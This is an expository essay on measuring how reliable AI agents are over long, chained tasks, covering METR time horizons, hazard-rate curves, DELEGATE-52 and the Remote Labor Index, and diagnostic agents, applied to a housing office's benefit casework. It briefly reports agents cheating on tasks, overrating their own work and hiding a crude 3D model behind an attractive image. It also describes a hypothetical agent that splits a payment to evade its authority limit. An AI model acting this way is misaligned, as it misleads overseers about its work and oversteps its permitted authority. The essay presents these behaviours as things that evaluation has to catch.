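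In a final experiment, the researchers gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models failed on lists of more than about six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the compounding formula holds here, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. These results are from 2025 and developers have since replaced all four models, so today's limits are probably much higher.

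At one error in 10,000 steps, 99.7% of 30-step applications would be free of errors, but every step in the housing office is more complicated than looking up a number and adding it. Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where an agent has many possible actions and its accuracy varies between them. Tests that chain realistic tasks together, such as DELEGATE-52, are closer to those conditions.

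### Length in human working time

Real tasks rarely divide into countable steps, so METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an agent six times on every task and reviews the runs for cheating, which could inflate the result. Finally, it fits a curve to the successes and failures:

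ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates for each agent. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β. The 50% horizon is the task length at which P is 50%, and METR finds the 80% horizon the same way. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

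The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, METR originally reported 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a LessWrong post (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon was roughly five times as long as the 80% horizon across models. Someone who hears that a model "can do two-hour tasks" would probably not guess that it fails one in five 25-minute tasks.

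The original paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the later readings as about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and explains that the set contains few very long tasks, that METR often had to guess how long those take people, and that the best models now solve nearly everything in it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

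METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The gains appear uneven. Models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

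### What a long horizon means for the office

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can easily handle an application that takes a caseworker an hour, and METR itself warns against interpreting the number that way. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can score, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. Its testers also came to each task without background knowledge, so a task rated at two hours is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

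Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon is therefore perhaps two or three hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. Some of the gap may arise because experienced staff do more in an hour than new hires. OpenAI's agents also improved considerably, more than doubling their success rate on the longer tasks in seven months.

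In the same OpenAI report, success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. An office could see a similar spread between checking a register and resolving a contradictory lease. A time horizon may not even make sense for housing applications. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left out some data because the time tasks took people was too weakly related to whether agents succeeded. An application that a caseworker decides in ten minutes because she knows the landlord may be harder for an agent than a long but routine one.

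The office also cares less about long tasks than about very reliable short ones. METR points out that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, 20,000 housing applications are 20,000 fairly short tasks. The office wants to know how long a task can be if the agent has to complete it 99% of the time.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

METR does not report 99% horizons, so anybody who wants one has to extend a curve well beyond the success rates it measures. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible curve. It has a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is the same throughout the task. (The minutes are minutes of human working time.) This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps. If T is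 the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that completes day-long tasks half the time completes two-day tasks a quarter of the time. The horizon for any other success rate s is T × ln(s) / ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon is about a third of T, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one number to estimate per agent instead of two. He thought this suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

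In METR's data, people's success rate fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, compared with a predicted 6% or so. Perhaps people are better than AI agents at repairing their own errors.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate after Gus Hamilton had reanalysed the data with a Weibull curve. This curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of components, has an extra number k:

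P(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is Ord's original one. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people, and the estimate for every model was below 1. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout the task, but k had hardly changed. Ord found this convincing because the results were consistent across models. He was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was excellent but whose 80% horizon was only average. A lower k would have explained the difference, but the model's estimated k was similar to the others.

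For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a falling hazard rate succeeds more often on tasks longer than that horizon than it would with a constant rate, and less often on shorter tasks, which include nearly everything the housing office does. The table illustrates this with three curves for a hypothetical agent whose 50% horizon is 12 hours. The log-logistic row uses METR's type of curve, with β at 0.6, roughly the average METR found in its original data.

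| Curve | 80% horizon | Success on a one-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 52 min | 94% | 10 min |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 90% | 3 min 34 s |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 86% | 37 s |

With a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon is 720 minutes × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5), or 720 × 0.0145, which is about 10 minutes. For the Weibull curve, 0.0145 is raised to the power 1/0.6, giving 0.00086, so the horizon is 720 minutes × 0.00086, or 37 seconds. Ord estimated that the log-logistic horizon was 20 times the Weibull horizon. That ratio would give about 12 minutes here, which is more than the table shows, because the result is very sensitive to the steepness of the fitted curve.

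For one-hour applications, the curves give between about 1,100 and 2,900 failures a year out of 20,000. None comes near 99% success at that length, but that will change if horizons at every success rate keep growing at the same pace. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar, because the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot. At that pace, the 99% horizon would reach 12 hours about two years after the 50% horizon did if the hazard rate is constant, and nearly three and a half years after under the Weibull curve.

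### Why the data cannot settle it

All three curves pass through the same point at 50% and stay fairly close between there and 80%, where METR has plenty of both successes and failures. They separate where failures are rare. Suppose METR tried the agent in the table on 50 tasks of about ten minutes each. The constant hazard rate predicts 0.5 failures, the log-logistic curve 1.2 and the Weibull curve 2.6. Two failures would not be enough to tell which curve was right, and if one of the failed tasks turned out to have a faulty scoring program, the result would have to be reinterpreted. METR gives much the same reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could change the answer.

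According to Ord, the log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but he slightly favours the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism. He regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. The Weibull is hard to take literally at that extreme, because with the human value of k, a person with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of half a second.

More recent work casts doubt on all such smooth curves for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the standard curve did. An agent's success rate may therefore hardly improve as tasks shorten from half an hour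 to a few minutes, and two of the table's three estimates of a 99% horizon fall in that range.

Repeating runs of the same task adds limited information because the agent usually gets the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures. If only task length mattered and each run were independent, about 60% would have. METR found a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length mostly means that the agent can do some of those tasks and can't do others.

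Such a mixture could also produce the falling hazard rate. METR's data record whether an agent completed each task, and the hazard rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. If some kinds of task are easier per minute than others, the hard ones account for most of the early failures, and the long tasks that agents complete are mainly easy ones. Ord noted in his first paper that the combined hazard rate would then appear to fall even if it were constant within each task. In that case, a k of 0.6 would not show that agents get better as they work through a task.

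## What happens when tasks are chained into whole jobs

METR's results are only indirect evidence of how errors build up within one job. Researchers can observe this more directly by having a model edit the same document many times and checking it along the way. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) did this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. The best models can make a single edit and reverse it with little damage, so the benchmark is a good test of whether a chain of good steps produces a good result.

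### Twenty edits to one document

Scoring edits usually requires someone to write out the correct document for each one, which is too much work for thousands of edits. Laban and colleagues instead paired every edit with its inverse. The model carries out one instruction, then a new session with no memory of the first carries out an instruction to reverse it. A perfect model would restore the original, so a program only has to compare the two versions. Ten of these round trips in a row make 20 interactions.

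One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by category of expense, and its inverse is to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. Suppose the model drops a payment while sorting the expenses. The second session doesn't include the original ledger, so the merged ledger is one payment short. The next round trip, which might convert the amounts to euros and back, starts from the damaged ledger. The model also receives five documents it doesn't need, including the organisation's reimbursement policy, because people at work seldom have only the relevant papers in front of them.

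The reconstruction score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version that exists after k/2 round trips, and sim is their similarity, from 0 to 1. The researchers report it as a percentage. For each field they wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares the parts. In a recipe, for example, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. A model loses nothing by writing 0.2 kg of butter for 200 g, but it loses a lot by writing 800 g.

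DELEGATE-52 has 310 work environments in 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, at most a few thousand words long, and five to ten possible edits. All 19 models tested did progressively more damage to the documents. Over 20 interactions, the three best models lost a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was half.

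| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Score after 20 if every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python programming was the only field in which most models were ready, with 17 of 19 preserving the code essentially intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on code and other highly structured, repetitive documents than on ordinary prose. They also did worse at reorganising a whole document, by splitting, merging or classifying its contents,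 than at changing some text in place.

The threshold of 98 is a convention, and meeting it wouldn't make an agent safe for the housing office, because a case file can score 98 and still have the wrong rent in it.

### Predicting a long run from a short one

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were practically level after two interactions, but Kimi K2.5 was almost 16 points ahead after 20. Laban and colleagues conclude that short runs don't always predict long ones, and that finding out how a model handles long work requires testing it on long work.

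That claim is right about the amount of damage, but short runs predicted the ranking of the models fairly well. The rank correlation between the 19 models' scores after two interactions and after 20 is 0.97. Very weak models account for some of that correlation, but it is still 0.85 among the nine models that started above 90. An office choosing three of the 19 models could have relied on the first round trip and lost very little.

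It couldn't have worked out how much of a document would survive. The last column of the table estimates this with the compounding formula, treating the first score as the share of the document that survives each round trip. This is only a rough analogy, because the score measures similarity, not probability. The estimate is too low for all five models, by 7 points for GPT-5 and 25 for Kimi K2.5, and their first scores don't indicate which model would exceed it by so much.

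The damage is also very uneven. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a single round trip that lowered a document's score by at least 10 points, and found that these failures accounted for about 80% of the damage. Between failures, models often completed round trips with almost no loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of its runs by the first round trip and in 38.1% by the tenth. The average score of 80.9 therefore poorly describes most individual documents, since over 60% never had a critical failure while others lost a large part of their content at once.

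If the risk had stayed at 6.5% per round trip, about 49% of the runs would have had a critical failure. The risk therefore fell as the runs went on, perhaps because the documents, like METR's tasks, vary in difficulty. Most environments also have fewer than ten edits, so the later round trips repeat edits the model has already made, and a model that got through an edit once can probably do it again.

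Weaker models mostly damage content by deleting it, while the best ones mostly keep it but introduce errors. This makes a better model's errors harder to notice in one respect. A caseworker could spot a missing payslip by counting the entries in a file, but counting wouldn't reveal that the agent had changed a rent of 640 to 460.

### How far the result carries over

In the main experiment, models had no tools. They received the documents as text and had to write out the edited versions, which gave them many chances to alter something they should have left alone. Software that changes only the relevant lines should do less damage.

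Laban and colleagues tested this with a basic harness that let four OpenAI models read and write files and run code. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points after 20 interactions; GPT-5.4 lost 3 points. The harness made the models read two to five times as much text, and they still tended to write out files themselves. Even GPT-5.4, which used code far more than GPT-4.1 did, wrote files directly a little more often than it ran code.

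This tells us little about a good harness, as the researchers acknowledge. They repeated the point in May in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and field-specific tools. That is plausible, and it agrees with the earlier calculation of how much a check at each step can help. But the follow-up gives no measurements of such a system, so an office that buys one would have to ask the supplier for them or run the test itself.

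A more awkward limitation is that real users would rarely request the inverse edits, such as putting a ledger back together after splitting it by category. Some of the damage must come from these edits, but it's impossible to tell from a round trip's score which half went wrong. Twenty useful edits in a row might therefore do less harm than the scores suggest.

The method can also overrate a model, because an edit that is only half done is easier to reverse. Laban and colleagues used a language model to review the steps, and it classified about one in six as only partly carried out. A high score shows that the content survived, but not that the model made the requested change.

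Other conditions in the main experiment were mild. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 with documents of 10,000 tokens. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20, so a short test would have made document length look almost harmless. Removing the irrelevant papers raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. In runs extended to 100 interactions, its score fell below 60 and was still falling, though more slowly than at first.

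The housing office can avoid some of this by never letting the agent rewrite a case file. It could make the applicant's letters and the register extracts read-only for the agent, and have it enter results one field at a time. The agent could still misread the rent at step 4, but it could not accidentally alter the recorded rent at step 20. DELEGATE-52 doesn't measure how much difference this would make.

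The scores are probably out of date, because developers have since released stronger models. GPT-4o ended at 14.7, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, ended at 71.5. A newer model may well end above 90, but the office would still have to test it on a long run to find out.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Every instruction in DELEGATE-52 is complete, but the housing office learns about a case gradually. For example, an applicant sends a letter, then a payslip, and three weeks later mentions that her partner has moved in.

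Laban, Neville and two other researchers had studied this problem earlier in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split complete task instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. Models often guessed the missing details, answered too early, and then relied too heavily on that first answer. In the office, an agent with this habit might calculate a tenant's allowance as if they were single and keep that amount after learning about the partner.

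Those models are well out of date, so 39% is probably a poor estimate for current ones. But the problem may persist. In 2026, Laban and colleagues still expected that spreading DELEGATE-52's instructions over several turns would increase the damage.

### Whole freelance projects

Document editing is only one part of most jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 complete projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Most of the projects came from experienced freelancers who had already done the work. Each includes a client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

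Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, but high agreement is easier to reach when nearly every project fails.

In October 2025, AI agents failed at nearly every freelance job they were tested on. The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

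With 240 projects, chance could move Fable 5's result by about 5 points either way, so the improvement since October is clearly real. It is also good evidence of general progress, because the projects cover 23 categories of work and the researchers keep 230 of them private, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the test.

Better models explain only part of the improvement, because the test conditions also changed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a spending limit of $30 per project at launch. In the latest round, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer models also ran in stronger harnesses, with up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this critic improved results, since agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Whether an improvement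 comes from the model or the harness matters little to the housing office, provided that it buys the same combination.

### What a low automation rate says about the office

Fable 5 failed about five in six of the freelance projects, while scores on GDPval were much higher. The two tests differ in too many ways for this gap to show that chaining tasks together ruins the results. Many of the freelance projects need design, video or 3D work, which the agents did poorly. An agent that draws badly can fail a project without making any error in a long chain of steps.

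The written reasons for rejection help a little. In the first round, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the products, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some products had more than one of these problems. Much of the poor quality concerned pictures and sound, which the housing office doesn't need. The incomplete and inconsistent work is more worrying. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and others drew a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. An office agent could similarly pay one amount and state another in the notice.

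Agents did relatively well at writing reports and retrieving data, which are closer to the office's work, so their success rate at the office could be much higher than 16%. The test doesn't show how much higher, because it contains no benefit applications.

There is reason to be careful with estimates based on length. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken a professional, the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. A person may need hours to make a piece of digital art that a model finishes in minutes, while a skilled musician can quickly transcribe music that the model can't. The compounding formula may still hold, because human hours are a poor measure of how many steps a model takes. But the result suggests that the office would learn more by finding out which of its 30 steps the agent does badly than by counting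 them.

Finished work can also look better than it is. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to produce realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had passed 6.25%. Like the evaluator, a caseworker reading an agent's decision letter would have to open the calculation and the register extracts to see whether they support it.

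Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client, and made sure each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the job. DELEGATE-52 likewise supplies every document an edit requires. The housing office's files are often incomplete, so even a perfect result on both tests would not show whether its agent asks for what is missing.

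## Gathering facts, asking, stopping and staying within authority

When a file is incomplete, the housing office's agent has to decide which fact to look for next, whether it has enough to decide the case, whether to ask the applicant or refer the case to a caseworker, and whether it is allowed to take the action it is considering. Text tasks don't require these judgements because whoever sets the task has already made them.

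The office can test each judgement with an application written for the purpose.

| Judgement | Test application | Pass in the trajectory | Fail in the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fact to seek next | The March payslip is missing | The agent asks the applicant for that payslip and leaves her income blank until it arrives | It copies the figure from an old payslip, or asks for every paper again |
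| Whether the facts suffice | An employer's letter says the applicant's job ended in March, but the earnings register shows a new job from April | It checks the register before it calculates | It reads the letter, enters an income of zero and calculates |
| Whether to ask or refer | One register lists the applicant as living alone, another lists a partner at her address | It records both entries, then asks her or refers the case | It uses one entry and never mentions the other |
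| Whether an action is permitted | The rules give 430 a month, but the agent may grant only up to 400 | It refers the case with its calculation | It grants 400, or splits the money into two payments |

Testers have to score the trajectory as well as the outcome, because an agent can reach the right outcome by luck. If the applicant's earnings haven't changed since last year, an agent that copies last year's figure will pay her the correct amount, but it will pay the wrong amount to an applicant whose earnings have risen. A program can do some of the scoring, such as checking whether the agent called the earnings register before it calculated the amount, but a person has to judge whether a question in a letter to the applicant is clear.

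Each test also needs a matching version in which the agent should go ahead, such as the same file with the March payslip included, or an entitlement of 390 a month. Otherwise, an agent that referred every case would score well.

The office will probably have to write these applications itself. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all their criteria for public-sector use. They looked for realistic, connected tasks of the kind public bodies perform, and for reports of cost and fairness as well as success. An agent could decide every case correctly and still treat people with foreign names unfairly by demanding extra proof from them. If two files differ only in the applicant's name, the agent should ask for the same documents in both.

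### Diagnosis as a test of gathering facts

Medicine is a good field for studying these judgements because doctors also start with incomplete files and hospital records include the results of further tests.

By 2024, language models were scoring well above the pass mark in medical licensing exams, which supply the facts with the question. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested models that had to gather facts themselves. They used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four diseases. Each model read the patient's account of the illness, then requested examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it was ready to diagnose. Data rules kept the researchers from sending the records to commercial services, so they tested Llama 2, an open model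 from 2023, and others built on it.

Even when given all the facts, the models scored 16 to 25 points below doctors on a sample of 80 patients. When three of the models had to gather the facts themselves, their accuracy fell by another 11 to 13 points, to between 46% and 55%. They tended to diagnose too early. One requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients, though every relevant guideline recommends it. Another often left out the enzyme test needed to diagnose pancreatitis.

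Those scores are out of date, and some of the models couldn't even reliably tell whether a laboratory value was above or below the normal range printed next to it. The study's design is still useful because it separates errors in gathering facts from errors made with all the facts available. The office could run its agent on complete files, then on the same files with some papers withheld until the agent requests them. The drop in accuracy would show how much the agent loses by having to gather facts.

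A year later, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) reported very different results in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The Microsoft team turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step test. A physician or an AI system first reads two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers each request with only the information it covers. The researchers scored the final diagnosis and added up the price of the tests.

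They also built a harness in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One role ranks the possible diagnoses, another chooses the tests that best distinguish them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the cost and check the form of the requests. Running on OpenAI's o3, the panel diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly, with about $2,400 of visits and tests per patient. Combining several panels raised accuracy to 85.5% and the cost to about $7,200. Twenty-one physicians averaged 19.9% accuracy at about $3,000.

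This comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. All of them were generalists, and the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source of medical information, mainly because the published cases are online. In practice, they could have looked things up, asked a colleague or sent the patient to a specialist. None of the patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. A housing test built the same way would include only applicants with undeclared income, and an agent that suspected everyone would score well.

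Comparing o3 with and without the panel is more informative for the office. Alone, o3 reached 78.6% and spent $7,850 per patient. With the panel and no budget limit, it spent 40% less and reached 81.9%, though the difference in accuracy could be chance. The panel seems to have improved the choice of which facts to gather more than the final diagnosis. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and he admitted drinking it. It then confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795. Likewise, an office agent that is unsure whether an applicant's partner has moved out should ask the applicant before it writes to the landlord.

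### How much of the gap has closed

Several studies from 2026 use ordinary emergency patients instead of puzzles from a journal. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRA, an agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and prescribes treatment in a sealed-off copy of a health-record system. On more than 500 real cases, it performed at or above the level of two groups of physicians.

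In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of MIRA with three language models on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. It correctly diagnosed between 86.1% and 91.7% of them. Four physicians in the MIRA study had correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a sample of 290. Bao and colleagues also report that the Microsoft system has since outscored generalists on emergency patients, which partly answers the objection that it had been shown to work only on rare cases.

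The claim that agents do better than physicians depends a good deal on the conditions, however. The doctors in the study by Hager and colleagues averaged between 87.5% and 92.5% on patients from the same hospital, but they were given all the facts and had only four diseases to consider. The agents' accuracy also differed greatly between diseases, which their averages don't show. Every system that Bao and colleagues tested got at least 98% of the appendicitis cases right, but none got more than 54% of the pneumonia cases right, of which there were only 21.

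Agents have also become much better at following guidelines. Decision2Care, an agent built by Bao and colleagues, began 95% of its work-ups with a physical examination. For 11 diseases, the researchers checked how often it obtained the test on which the guideline bases the diagnosis. In nine of them, it did so in 71% to 99% of runs. According to the team's automated evaluator, which reviewed only patients the agent had diagnosed correctly, 88.2% of the agent's drug decisions followed the guidelines, compared with 81.4% of the care the hospital documented on the first day. Following a guideline isn't always enough, though. Decision2Care chose to remove the appendix of all 147 patients it correctly diagnosed with appendicitis, while the hospital recorded the operation for 92.5% of them. Some of the other 11 or so patients may have had good reasons to wait.

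Agents are also less sensitive to how information is presented. When Hager and colleagues changed the order of the facts, one model's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18 points. Decision2Care's overall accuracy changed by at most about two points when Bao and colleagues reworded the questions, reordered the options or reformatted the record.

On recorded cases, agents have caught up with physicians at gathering facts for a diagnosis, and they mostly order the tests they should. They still seem to do somewhat better when they are given the facts. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a test with 10,000 cases and 19 diseases, larger models scored 82% to 88% when they had to choose each examination and test, but most models did worse this way than when diagnosing from a complete file. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, concludes that performance often declines when models have to get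 the facts by asking someone.

Recorded cases also make the work easier than it would be in a hospital. MIRA's simulated patient answers from the history in clinical notes, which a doctor wrote after questioning the patient, so much of the skilled questioning has already been done. An agent reading an applicant's first letter to the housing office doesn't have that help. AMIE, a medical agent from Google, matched physicians at planning patients' care, according to Nature Asia. Pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making* reports that the developers of MIRA and AMIE both consider it too early for real-world use.

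### Knowing when the facts suffice

Decision2Care makes it unusually easy to study when an agent stops gathering information. At each step, its model gives a probability to every available option instead of writing out its reasoning, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. For example, the agent orders a particular laboratory test if the probability that the patient needs it now is at least 0.5. At the end, the model gives a confidence score for its diagnosis, and any case below 0.70 goes to a clinician.

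Bao and colleagues found that the agent kept 269 of the 546 cases and diagnosed 265 of them correctly, or 98.5%. It passed the other 277 to clinicians, though it had diagnosed 210 of those correctly. If the housing office got the same proportions, its agent would decide about 9,900 of the 20,000 applications and make errors in about 150 of them. It would refer about 10,100, including some 7,700 that it would have decided correctly. This could be a good arrangement, since caseworkers would have about half as many applications to decide, but that depends on what the 150 errors are.

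In each of the four cases that the agent kept and got wrong, a single imaging report had raised its confidence from below 0.5 to above 0.7. One patient had pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report called the findings compatible with an inflamed gallbladder. The agent adopted that diagnosis and never ordered the enzyme test for pancreatitis. When the researchers later added the enzyme result, the diagnosis stayed wrong, but confidence dropped to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician. The employer's letter in the housing test could mislead an agent in a similar way, because it looks official and seems to settle the question of income before the agent has checked the register.

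The team also degraded the evidence in two experiments. When they withheld the patients' histories, the agent kept 35% of cases instead of 50%, and 97.5% of those it kept were still right. When they replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, it kept only 4% and was wrong about roughly one in six of those. An agent should keep fewer cases when its evidence gets worse, as this one did.

The office could do the same with old applications whose correct result it knows. It would remove the payslip from some and alter the amount in others to contradict the earnings register, then count how many the agent still decides alone. If the number hardly changes, the agent either isn't using the payslip or doesn't notice when it is missing or wrong.

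### Asking the applicant or referring the case

An agent that asks too little bases decisions on guesses, while one that asks too much delays people's rent money and sends caseworkers files they didn't need to see. A test therefore has to measure both problems, as *AgentAbstain* did with its pairs of tasks.

The models in that test averaged 80.6% where they should act and 59.1% where they should hold back, so on average they handled both halves of a pair correctly between 40% and 59% of the time. If a is the success rate on one half and b the rate on the other, the share of pairs with both right is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of the two. Because separate averages leave such a wide range, the office should score its twin files as pairs. An agent that asks about the payslip both when it is missing and when it is there hasn't shown that it can tell the two files apart.

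An agent can also report insufficient evidence for the wrong reason. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) tests agents on retrieving facts from sets of matched electronic patient charts. Guidance raised the agents' success under strict scoring but made them less likely to judge correctly when the evidence was insufficient. The proposed explanation is that failed retrieval can hide errors of interpretation. An agent that never finds the relevant entry may be right by accident when it reports insufficient evidence, then misread the entry once it learns how to find it.

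In the test with two conflicting registers, a referral should therefore count as a pass only if the agent read both entries and named the conflict in its message. A referral for "missing information" after a failed query to one register should not count.

The office also has to decide beforehand which conflicts the agent should ask the applicant about and which it should refer to a caseworker. It might let the agent ask for a document that would settle the matter, such as proof that the applicant's former partner now rents elsewhere, but require a referral when somebody must decide whom to believe. Without such a rule, two testers could score the same trajectory differently.

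Test designers must also decide how to reply when the agent asks for something that isn't in the file. Hager and colleagues refused such requests. The Microsoft team began by answering "Not Available", but found that the system could take this as a sign that it was on the wrong track. They then had a language model invent results that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the replies, real and invented, flagged only eight as potentially problematic. *Safe to Stop?* (2026), a test of when a diagnostic agent may safely stop, marks the result as unrecorded and still charges for the test.

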